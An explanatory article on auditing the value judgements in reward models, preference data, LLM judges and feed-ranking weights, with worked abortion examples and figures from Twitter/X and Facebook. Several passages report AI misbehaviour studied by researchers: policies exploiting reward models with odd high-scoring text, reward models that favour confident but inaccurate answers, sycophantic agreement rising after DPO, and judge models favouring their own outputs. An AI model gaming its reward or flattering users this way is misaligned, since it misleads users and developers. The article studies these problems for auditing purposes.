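# Auditing the value judgements in reward models, preference data and ranking systems

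## How human judgements become scores

Developers of AI systems often need a number for something that people can only judge, such as which of two chatbot answers is better or which of several thousand posts a social network should show a user first. They use reward models, preference datasets and ranking systems to produce those numbers. A preference dataset contains prompts, each with two or more candidate responses and a label for the one preferred by an annotator, who may be a person or a model used in place of one. Developers train a reward model on this data to give any response a single score for how much people would prefer it. A ranking system orders posts, videos or search results by a score that it usually computes from predictions of what users will do.

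These scores shape how AI models behave and what people see online. They depend on value judgements, which are choices about what is better where informed people can reasonably disagree. An audit tries to find out which value judgements a system contains, whose they are and where they came from.

### One comparison, from prompt to score

A language model might write two responses to the prompt "Is abortion wrong?" Response A sets out the main moral arguments on each side without taking one. Response B calls the question a personal matter and declines to discuss it further. An annotator picks A, and the dataset gains one row containing the prompt, the two responses and a label marking A as preferred. The row doesn't record why the annotator chose A, which may have been for its balance, greater length or tone, or because the annotator dislikes refusals.

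To turn many such rows into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. With r(A) and r(B) for the two scores, it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the gap is 1 and the probability is about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%.

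Training fits the scores to the labels. For each labelled pair, the developer computes a penalty, −log P, where P is the probability that the formula assigns to the response the annotator chose. A gap of 1 in favour of the chosen response gives a penalty of 0.31, while the same gap in favour of the other response gives 1.31. Training then adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the average penalty. If 73 of 100 similar annotators chose A, the average penalty is lowest when A scores about 1 higher. The gap therefore reflects how many annotators preferred A, and is a poor measure of how strongly any of them felt.

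Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. An auditor can therefore compare scores only between responses to the same prompt. If an answer about abortion scores 4 and an answer about euthanasia scores 1, that is no evidence that the model favours the first.

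In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) documented the whole process for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following version of GPT-3. They used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter language model with its last layer removed so that it would output a single number instead of predicting the next word.

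The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. When the researchers trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of the contractors, the models predicted those contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining fifth's with 69.6%. The small drop is some evidence that the models had learned more than individual quirks, though all the contractors had passed the same screening. According to the paper, the procedure aligns a model with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and researchers.

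### From score to policy

The developer uses the reward model to train another model, called the policy. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT went through this stage on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's scores instead of new human labels.

Left to itself, such a process finds odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. For a prompt x and a response y, the policy maximises the average of

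r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives the response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. As Rafailov and colleagues show, the best possible policy under this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

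Suppose, for example, that the reference model is equally likely to write A or B, and the score gap is 1. With β at 1, the ideal policy favours A by 2.7 to 1, which is again 73%. With β at 0.1, it favours A by about 22,000 to 1, so it almost always writes A even though a quarter of the annotators preferred B. Real training runs stop short of this ideal, but a weaker penalty still moves the policy further towards the majority's preference.

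### Four forms of the signal

A separate reward model is the most visible form a preference signal takes, because someone can query it and read off a score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, dispenses with it. Their derivation starts from the ideal policy above and solves for the reward, which gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

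The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two responses. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on the labelled pairs. The first term is the implicit reward, which is higher the more likely training has made a response relative to the reference model. If training doubles the probability of response A and halves that of response B, the gap in implicit reward is 1.39 when β is 1, which corresponds to an 80% preference for A. When β is 0.1, the same shift corresponds to only a 53% preference. An auditor needs both models to recover the scores, and also needs the value of β to convert them into preference probabilities.

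An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts to grade or compare responses, often using a rubric, which is a set of written criteria. The prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall. It reserves "essential" for critical facts and safety checks and puts style and extra depth under "optional", which is already a view about what matters in an answer. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the reward is the importance-weighted mean of those scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

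A rubric for the abortion question might have three criteria: arguments on both sides (weight 5), an accurate statement of the law (weight 3) and brevity (weight 1). A response with grades of 4, 2 and 0 out of 4 would score 0.72. Swapping the first two weights would lower the score to 0.61, although the response and its grades are the same.

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li et al., 2026), a post by OpenAI researchers, describes the tradeoff between rubrics and reward models. Anyone can read and edit a rubric, but developers check it against only a small set of human preferences. A reward model learns from far more human data, but its developers may not fully understand what it has learned. Generative reward models fall somewhere between the two. They are language models that reason in writing before giving a score, and developers can both train them on preference data and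 give them rubrics.

A typical feed ranking system predicts the probability that the user will respond to each post in various ways, such as liking, replying to or sharing it. It multiplies each probability by a ranking weight and adds up the results. In an invented example with two posts about abortion, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A provocative post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.30. A calmer post with chances of 20% and 0.5% scores 0.25 and appears lower. If the reply weight were 5, the order would be reversed. The system uses these weights in place of a person's judgement about which post is better.

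### What developers use

Reports from developers that release their models' weights include examples of all three language-model forms. The chip maker NVIDIA has used two kinds of reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes one trained on 82,000 preference pairs, some annotated by humans and some constructed. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from the same month, describes a generative reward model, which NVIDIA chose on the grounds that such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones and are harder for a policy to exploit. NVIDIA trained it on human preference data, including votes from the public comparison site LMArena, and on a synthetic safety set. NVIDIA kept that design in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026).

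*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, applies DPO to pairs in which a stronger model wrote the preferred response and a weaker model wrote the rejected one. The report presents this stage as a way to gain capability, whereas earlier work presented preference tuning mainly as a way to match human values.

*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes training that combines fixed rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. The training objectives include "emotional intelligence" alongside correctness and task-specific quality, and responses by human experts serve as examples of style.

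*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs furthest from the InstructGPT design. For tasks without a checkable answer, DeepSeek replaced conventional scalar reward models with rubric-guided data and a generative reward model, and the same network writes and grades the responses. According to the report, a minimal set of human annotations is enough because the model generalises from them using its own reasoning. If so, the value judgements in the grades come largely from the rubrics and what the model had already learned, and much less from human annotators.

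### Where a value judgement can enter

A value judgement can enter at any of seven points, most of them well before anyone computes a score.

| Point of entry | In the abortion example |
|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | If every abortion prompt asks about clinics and waiting times, the dataset records nothing about how people want the moral question answered. |
| Generation of candidate responses | If both candidates decline to take a side, no annotator can show a preference for an answer that takes one. |
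| Instructions to annotators | A guideline that favours neutrality settles the choice between a balanced answer and a committed one before anyone reads them. |
| Choice of annotators | A panel of seminarians and a panel of clinic nurses would probably label many of the same pairs differently. |
| Aggregation of labels | A majority vote stores the same label when 60 of 100 annotators prefer A as when all 100 do. |
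| Base model | Two reward models with identical training labels can still score "it is the woman's choice" differently, because they started from different language models. |
| Choice of measured behaviour | A feed that rewards replies tends to lift a post that starts a quarrel above one that readers quietly find useful. |

Candidate responses deserve more attention than they usually get, because they limit which preferences a dataset can record. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares two datasets whose annotators had the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM sampled responses independently from 21 language models. On topics such as abortion, those responses differed mainly in whether they engaged with the topic at all. Community Alignment used a single model, prompted to give four responses with "diverse values", and these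 differed in content, such as whether an answer brought up social justice. PRISM can therefore show that annotators favour substantive answers to abortion prompts, which won 11 percentage points more often at equal length, but it shows much less about which substantive answer they favour.

Candidate responses can introduce a tendency into preference data that no annotator chose. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined Olmo 3's DPO data, which includes 125,000 pairs that match a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and label the larger model's response as preferred by design. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with the user) more than doubled after the DPO stage. Training on these pairs alone produced a higher rate than training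 on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

The instructions given to annotators can conflict with the developer's own aims. Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data. For the final evaluation, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the paper says is what the researchers "really care about". Sodhi and colleagues report a narrower case, in which OpenAI trained a reward model for web pages on human comparisons of visual appeal. The model gave the higher score to a better-looking page with broken buttons, because the comparisons it was trained on had little to do with whether a page worked.

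Sodhi and colleagues studied two reward models, one for annotators resembling ordinary ChatGPT users and one for experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The ordinary-user model rewarded confident answers that accept the user's premise, while the expert model put more weight on accuracy and on short refusals. The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the annotators. Replacing people with a model introduces a different kind of bias. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) notes that GPT-4 tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to write like it.

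### Values, errors and artefacts

An audit can find factual errors as well as value judgements. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of an online textbook on learning from human feedback, describes preferences as what developers use "when there is no right answer", as when choosing the better of two poems. If a question does have a right answer, a label can be mistaken, and someone can check it. For example, an annotator who prefers a response claiming that abortion is illegal in every US state has made an error.

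A superficial artefact is a feature of the text that affects labels even though few people would give it as a reason for their choice. Length is the standard example. Movva and colleagues therefore control for the difference in word count in all their estimates, and they still find that headings, lists and bold type raise a response's win rate on LMArena by 19 percentage points.

Whether length is an artefact depends on who is asked. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes a bonus for concise responses. Brevity is a deliberate objective there, because shorter responses cost less to generate. On the abortion question, length may be part of the substance, because a fair account of both positions takes more words than a verdict. If so, an analyst who holds length constant will attribute to length some of what annotators valued as thoroughness.

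Confidence is a harder case still. One rubric that Sodhi and colleagues extracted from the ordinary-user reward model rewards concrete output "even if minor inaccuracies". They treat this as a risk, since a policy trained on such scores could learn to make things up confidently. A user who wants a quick rough draft might defend the same trade-off. Both can be right, because each false sentence is an error, but how much accuracy to give up for usefulness is a value judgement.

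A workable test of whether a disagreement reflects a real moral difference is to correct the facts, hold the suspected artefact constant and see whether informed people still disagree. Raw disagreement in the labels cannot show this, because it does not separate moral difference from carelessness. The 27% of cases in which InstructGPT's annotators differed may include both.

### What each level of access allows

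Someone with access only to a policy's outputs can ask the abortion question hundreds of times, vary the wording, and count how often the answer takes a side. These counts measure behaviour, which reflects the reference model and safety training as well as the reward, and more than one reward could have produced them. Even the policy's output probabilities may help little. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined these probabilities in fine-tuned models using a one-word question. They found that the most probable words were mostly common ones such as "The" and "A", though they acknowledge that other prompts might have worked better.

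An auditor with access to a reward model's scores can run controlled comparisons, such as changing "unborn child" to "fetus" in an answer about abortion and measuring the difference in score. Christian and colleagues used ten open reward models to score every token (a word or word fragment) in each model's vocabulary as an answer to one question. The vocabularies held about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. Sodhi and colleagues used a reward model's scores to search for a written rubric that reproduces its choices. For the ordinary-user model, the rubric agreed with about 76% of the choices.

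An auditor who has the weights can run as many such tests as the computing budget allows, look at the model's internal activations and compare the model with the one it started from. A policy trained with DPO has no separate scorer to query, so the most direct way to calculate its implicit reward is to use the weights of the policy and its reference model.

An auditor with access to the data can examine the earlier stages. The prompts and responses are enough to work out what a dataset can measure, even before anyone has labelled them. The labels then show what annotators chose, and if the records identify the annotators, even by a code, the auditor can ask whose choices they were. A full audit also needs the scores or the weights, because the data cannot show what a particular model learned from them.

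To audit a system like DeepSeek-V4, where the policy grades its own work, an outsider would ask for the rubrics and the human annotations behind them. For a feed, the equivalent documents are the list of predicted behaviours and the ranking weights. Without these documents, the outsider can only observe outputs, for example by comparing what is shown to different accounts.

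## Choosing which values to look for and what to compare them with

Before looking at any scores or labels, an auditor has to decide which values to look for and what would count as a fault. Both decisions are value judgements. Suppose a reward model prefers the answer "It is the woman's choice" to "Every life is sacred". An auditor whose list of values includes freedom but not sanctity can name the value behind the first answer but not the one behind the second. Even with both values on the list, the auditor still needs a standard for judging whether the model ought to favour either answer.

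### Four lists of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values describes the motivations that guide people across cultures. The latest version has 19 values, including achievement, caring, stimulation and the freedom to determine one's own actions. Schwartz arranges them in a circle that shows which values support each other and which conflict, such as achievement and caring. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) chose this list for labelling posts because a feed has to promote some values at the expense of others. They accept that people hold many more than 19 values, but argue that most specific values are special cases of the broad ones.

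Schwartz's list describes what people want from life, which is different from what makes an answer good. It has no obvious entry for accuracy or for admitting uncertainty. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) object that the list also leaves out accountability and transparency, and they built their own list for auditing preference data.

The "Big Two" of social psychology are agency, which covers individual goals such as success and freedom, and communion, which covers relationships such as family and friendship. Psychologists published a dictionary of agency and communion words in 2019, building on research which found that recommendation letters describe women as more communal and less agentic than men. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used this dictionary to compare reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Many of its entries are only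 the beginnings of words, and automatic completion would have turned "win" into "winter", so they completed the entries by hand, which produced 963 words. Some values are hard to place in either category, such as "every life is sacred", which fits neither well, although "the woman's choice" fits under agency.

Moral foundations theory has the opposite gap. Its five headings are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, so it covers the sacredness of life but has no heading for personal freedom, knowledge or achievement. Psychologists built the first moral foundations dictionary in 2009 to compare the moral language of liberal and conservative public leaders, for example in sermons. The 2020 version that Christian and colleagues used lists both virtues and vices, but they kept only the virtues to make the analysis manageable.

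Experts compiled both dictionaries and checked them against people's behaviour or self-descriptions. This is good evidence that the words reveal something about human writers, but weaker evidence about a reward model, which scores text it did not write. Word lists also don't show which side a text takes, since "protect the child" and "protect the woman" both use the language of care.

*Value Imprint* groups values under seven headings: information seeking, wisdom and knowledge, duty and accountability, civility and tolerance, empathy and helpfulness, well-being and peace, and justice with human and animal rights. Autonomy comes under justice, so "the woman's choice" would be classified under the same heading as cruelty to dogs. Obi and colleagues say that the list is mainly Western and does not work for preference data about code or mathematics.

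### Value Imprint and what it counted

To make the list, Obi and colleagues searched nine journals of philosophy, ethics and science studies for "human value" and collected 2,361 articles. They removed 35 duplicates, 158 articles they could not access and 425 items that were not research articles. They then excluded 1,623 articles that did not discuss values in a way relevant to AI, which left 120. They gave each remaining article one dominant value and grouped the values under the seven headings. The largest cut depended on the researchers' own view of what matters for AI, and they describe it as a subjective judgement.

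Five researchers at one American university then gave each of 6,501 texts a single label for its dominant value. The texts came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset, whose annotators had picked the more "helpful and harmless" of two responses. On 200 texts that all five labelled, their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They had discussed and practised the labelling beforehand, so the figure shows only that trained colleagues can apply the headings consistently, not that the headings are the right ones.

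The researchers used 80% of these labels to train a classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model suited to sorting text, and tested it on the rest. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of relevant texts that a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct. The score was 0.88 for justice and rights but only 0.63 for empathy and 0.65 for well-being. People also checked 500 of the classifier's results and found 84% of them correct.

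Obi and colleagues then ran the classifier on all 338,704 HH-RLHF texts, on 19,578 question-and-answer texts from OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons, and on 52,002 from Alpaca GPT-4, a set of instructions with responses by GPT-4. The table gives the two most common values overall and the rarest.

| Value | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 78.17% | 66.56% | 33.84% | 33.71% |
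| Information seeking | 5.67% | 26.45% | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 0.04% | 0.17% | 1.76% | 1.76% |

The top two values are hard to tell apart. A question about which branch of the military has the most personnel counted as wisdom and knowledge, while a question about where to get a flu vaccine counted as information seeking because it was more specific and urgent. Their combined share is more reliable, and it is at least 65% in every column. The smallest figures are the least reliable, because a share of 0.04% is about eight WebGPT texts and the classifier got roughly one in six results wrong in the human check.

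None of these figures shows what annotators preferred. For WebGPT, the researchers classified only the first of the two answers, whether or not the annotator had chosen it. Alpaca has only one response per instruction, so they had nothing to compare it with. HH-RLHF has both chosen and rejected responses, but their shares in the table differ by at most 0.13 percentage points.

One reason for this close match is that the two texts in an HH-RLHF pair contain the same conversation up to the last response. The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) of each text. If it kept the beginning, as such tools normally do, its input may have included little of the final response in longer conversations.

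The labels also tend to reflect what the user asked for. In one text labelled justice and rights, a user asks how to buy a slave and the assistant replies, "Are you sure you want to do that?" An auditor can learn from the label that the conversation raised a question of rights, but not whether the response took those rights seriously.

An auditor has to compare the responses within each pair to find which values annotators prefer. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, and in 20 of them only one response appeals to justice. If annotators choose that response in 18 of the 20, they strongly favour appeals to justice, even though these appear in only 1% of responses. Knowledge could appear in 80% of responses, and annotators might still choose the response that includes it in only half the pairs where the responses differ on it.

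Methods published since 2024 fill some of these gaps. Movva and colleagues find features in the response pairs without a preset list and test which ones predict annotators' choices. Christian and colleagues look for values in the reward model's scores instead of in the data. *Value Imprint* is still useful for the narrower purpose of roughly counting the situations a dataset covers. If conversations about rights hardly ever occur in a dataset, a model can't learn much from it about how to handle them.

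### Three standards of comparison

Obi and colleagues call justice and rights "underrepresented", which implies that there is a proper level. They defend this by arguing that a model for a field such as medicine or law enforcement should meet a minimum for the values that the field requires. A medical model, for example, should be able to reason about medical ethics. They do not say how high the minimum should be, so nobody can tell from 1.76% alone whether HH-RLHF falls short.

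An auditor who defends a normative principle of this kind can criticise both a developer's aims and a majority's opinions. But readers who reject the principle have no reason to accept the verdict, so the auditor has to state the principle openly and argue for it.

Using a developer's own published specification avoids that dispute, because the auditor only has to check whether the system does what the developer said it would. This standard works well for holding a company to its word, but it cannot reveal faults in the specification. A mismatch can also be hard to trace because, as Christian and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper, developers write the guidelines for preference data but crowdworkers interpret them.

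The third option is to compare the system with the opinions of a named population. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, does this with OpinionQA, a set of questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans, and with PRISM. This gives the auditor a numerical target, but the target changes with the population. Elle treats the comparison as descriptive and says it has no "correct" answers. An auditor who calls a mismatch a fault is also assuming that the model ought to agree with those people.

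The same finding can pass or fail depending on the standard it is compared with. Suppose a reward model gives identical scores to four answers about abortion: it should be legal in all cases, legal in most, illegal in most, or illegal in all. Elle's method turns scores into shares by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two answers. Because the scores are identical, each answer gets a 25% share.

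If the developer's specification requires neutrality on abortion, the result satisfies it. Suppose a survey of the model's users gives shares of 30%, 40%, 20% and 10% for the four answers. Compared with those users, the model underweights the most popular answer by 15 percentage points and overweights the least popular by the same amount, so it is a poor match. An auditor who believes women have a right to abortion will also find a fault, and so will one who believes a fetus has a right to life, but they would correct the scores in opposite directions. A third auditor, who thinks AI systems should not push people towards a moral view, would leave the scores alone.

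An auditor can apply more than one standard to the same system, as long as they report each verdict separately. Combining the verdicts into an overall grade would hide the disagreement the audit was meant to reveal.

### Survey answers that change with the format

Whatever the standard, the auditor needs a measurement that depends more on the model than on how the question was asked. Many researchers give language models questionnaires that psychologists and pollsters wrote for people. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) proposes as a minimum requirement that a model's answers should not change drastically when a question changes in form but not in meaning. People don't fully meet this requirement either, since question order and framing also affect their survey answers.

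In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options and, separately, changed whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answers of people in 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114, and the format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that. A study that used only one format could therefore report a cultural leaning that would disappear in another format.

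They also had the models judge pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.77 on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation, but only 0.015 on attitudes to hierarchy. Some measured preferences are evidently much more fragile than others, so an auditor can't assume that a check on one value covers the rest.

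An earlier study, which made GPT-4o choose between two options, had reported that the model valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. They again found unequal preferences when they used a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they used a five-point scale that included "no preference", GPT-4o chose "no preference" in 100% of comparisons.

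Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced choice largely constructed the preference. This is a persuasive criticism of the claim that the model has a deep bias, but it doesn't prove that the model is neutral. A developer may have trained it to decline such comparisons, and a model that has to rank patients for a scarce treatment can't always answer "no preference". Khan and colleagues also say that their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid, and recommend that researchers register their methods in advance.

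*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared five wordings of each task and measured how much the results varied between wordings, as a percentage of the average. The variation was 9.3% for a standard values questionnaire and 2.5% when models had to decide what to do in concrete scenarios. Decisions may therefore be a steadier measure than self-description, although the job-letter experiment shows that larger changes of format can also change decisions.

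In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) found that the prompting method could make models look more or less similar to human respondents than they were. Two common measures of that similarity also correlated only weakly with each other, so the choice of measure can change which model looks closest to a population. Libovický recommends letting the model reason before it answers, sampling dozens of answers and reporting several measures.

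There is also evidence of stability. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reviews research that fits a single set of preferences to a language model's answers, and reports that these preferences stay coherent when the questions are translated into seven languages, rephrased or given different option labels. This is compatible with the GPT-4o result, because a model can choose consistently between the same two options however the question is phrased and still abandon that choice when a neutral option is available.

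### Scoring fixed answers instead

Elle addresses these problems by having a reward model score every answer option to a survey question, instead of asking a model to write an answer. Refusals and unusable replies therefore can't spoil the measurement, and the auditor also gets scores for options that a chatbot would never have picked.

The method still depends on how the auditor presents the question. Elle varied the order, labels and display of the options and the length of the prompt. The ranking of the answers remained stable, but the check covered only one survey question, about whether robots or computers would take over the respondent's work. Elle also removed the surveys' refusal option. A reward model can still express indifference by giving equal scores, as in the abortion example, but an auditor can't tell from those scores whether the model has learned to be neutral or has learned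 nothing about the subject.

In 2025, Christian and colleagues used reward models to score single words as answers and found two further distortions. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The models also gave common words higher scores than human preferences justified, so a value word could score well partly because it is common.

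In their 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues used 54 question wordings, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. If a reward model favours a value, words for that value should rank higher as answers to the first kind of question and lower as answers to the second. The difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based models reversed between the two kinds of question for agency, communion and care, but kept the same direction for authority, loyalty and sanctity. An auditor who had asked only for the best thing would have reported that the models differ in how much they value authority, when they may instead differ in how highly they score authority words as answers to any question.

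## Reading and testing the ranking criteria of feeds and search engines

To rank posts, a feed's designers have to express some of their value judgements as numbers, such as how much a reply is worth compared with a like. An auditor can start by reading those numbers and then measure what the system shows people. Both steps are necessary because the published weights don't show which posts draw replies, and a sample of someone's feed rarely shows which criterion put a post there.

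Written out for a viewer u and a post i, the weighted sum behind a typical feed is

score(u, i) = w₁p₁(u, i) + w₂p₂(u, i) + … + wₖpₖ(u, i)

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, such as a like, and each w is that action's ranking weight. A model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but the company chooses the weights, so it makes sense to read the weights first.

### Twitter's weights and a worked example

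Twitter, now X, published much of its recommendation code in 2023, but an auditor who read only the main code would have missed the actual engagement weights. According to the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, every weight in the main code has a placeholder value of 0.0, the actual values are in a separate machine-learning repository, and the company can change them without releasing new code.

The weights in Twitter's recommendation algorithm have changed. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, quotes an early reading in which a reply is worth 27 reposts. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the revised weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply and 12 for a click through to a profile, so a reply is worth 27 likes but only 13.5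 reposts. An auditor should therefore record the date of the version along with the weight.

The social media vendor PostEverywhere gives the same figures and several more. A reply that the post's author engages with had the highest weight, 75. Negative feedback had a weight of −74 and a report −369.

Suppose a viewer's feed has two candidate posts about abortion. The model predicts that a quarrelsome post has a 4% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a repost and a 2% chance of a reply. A calm post has chances of 20%, 2% and 0.5%. With the revised 2023 weights, the scores are:

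Quarrelsome: 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 1 + 0.02 × 13.5 = 0.295

Calm: 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 + 0.005 × 13.5 = 0.188

The quarrelsome post ranks above the calm one, although the viewer is five times as likely to like the calm one. Replies supply 92% of the quarrelsome post's score. The calm post would need a 41.5% chance of a like to match that score.

Negative weights can reverse this ranking. If the quarrelsome post also had a 0.03% chance of being reported, it would lose 0.111 points and fall just below the calm one. An auditor who reads only the positive weights could easily get the order wrong.

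The formula multiplies each weight by the probability of an action, not by the number of times people have already taken it. One report therefore does not cancel hundreds of likes, although large weights are often misread that way. Rare actions need large weights to have much effect. To judge how much an action matters, an auditor should multiply its weight by its typical probability and see how much the product varies between posts.

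### What X has disclosed since 2023

Musk promised to keep the 2023 code up to date, but X did not release regular updates. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* says that X never updated the code, which is slightly too strong given the revised weights. In January 2026 X published code for a new system. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes Musk's promise to repeat the release every four weeks with notes for developers. X's documentation (2026) describes a 15 May release that added a pipeline outsiders can run from end to end.

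X added the weights in use to the published code later, on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) lists 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by direct message, 4 for following the author, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial, AI-assisted reading of the code, gives the same weights for the like, the reply and the copied link, and −234 for a report. It also describes a bonus of 15 on the reply weight for original posts whose author and viewer follow each other.

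These numbers change the outcome of the abortion example twice:

| Weights applied to the two posts | Quarrelsome post | Calm post |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, reply weight 13.5 | 0.295 | 0.188 |
| August 2026, reply weight 5 | 0.125 | 0.145 |
| August 2026, both posts by mutual follows, reply weight 20 | 0.425 | 0.220 |

The lower reply weight puts the calm post first. But if both authors are the viewer's friends, the bonus moves the quarrel back to first place. The comparison leaves out link copying and the other new terms, which could change the order again.

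The adjustments made after the sum also contain value judgements. According to JOPR, the system multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, and does the same to replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, down to a minimum of 25%. The system can also move one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up towards fifteenth or sixteenth place. Someone at X had to decide how to weigh such an author's chance of reaching an audience against showing the viewer a post they would probably have enjoyed more.

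Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that the August release leaves out the systems that use X's AI model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules. X withheld them on the grounds that spammers could exploit them. It did introduce a page where a randomly chosen group of users can look up the labels that limit their posts' visibility, but these users cannot learn from the code how Grok came to predict a violation.

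A trained model also does more of the ranking than before. In 2023 Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement, whereas JOPR counts about sixty predictions in the 2026 code. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argued that data mattered much more than code in the earlier release, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. An auditor can learn from the weights that X values a reply ten times as much as a like with the same predicted probability, but not whether the model predicts replies to insults or to questions.

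Published code also does not prove what runs on the company's servers. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches the public code. According to Kumari, specialists reviewed the code before the August release, but reviewing code is a weaker check than comparing it with the live system.

### Facebook's points for comments and anger

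Facebook shows how a company can state a value and then fail to reflect it in its ranking weights. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, over posts from publishers and brands. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result.

The company then had to define "meaningful" in points. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* used internal documents to describe the system in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021). A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or message 30. A significant comment earned 30 points whether it was kind or insulting. The system then multiplied the points according to how the people involved knew each other.

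Facebook began giving emoji reactions extra weight in 2017, when it counted each one, including the angry face, as five likes, according to *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (2021), by Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the *Washington Post*. The company reasoned that a reaction takes more effort than a like and so is a stronger sign of interest. An employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

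Hagey and Horwitz also report that European political parties told Facebook the 2018 change had pushed them towards attacks. One Polish party estimated that negative posts had risen from 50% to 80% of its output. Researchers inside the company proposed removing a boost for posts that were likely to travel through long chains of reshares. According to an internal note from 2020, Zuckerberg did not want to apply this change broadly if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions, the measure Facebook had introduced to improve the feed. In its defence, the company said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

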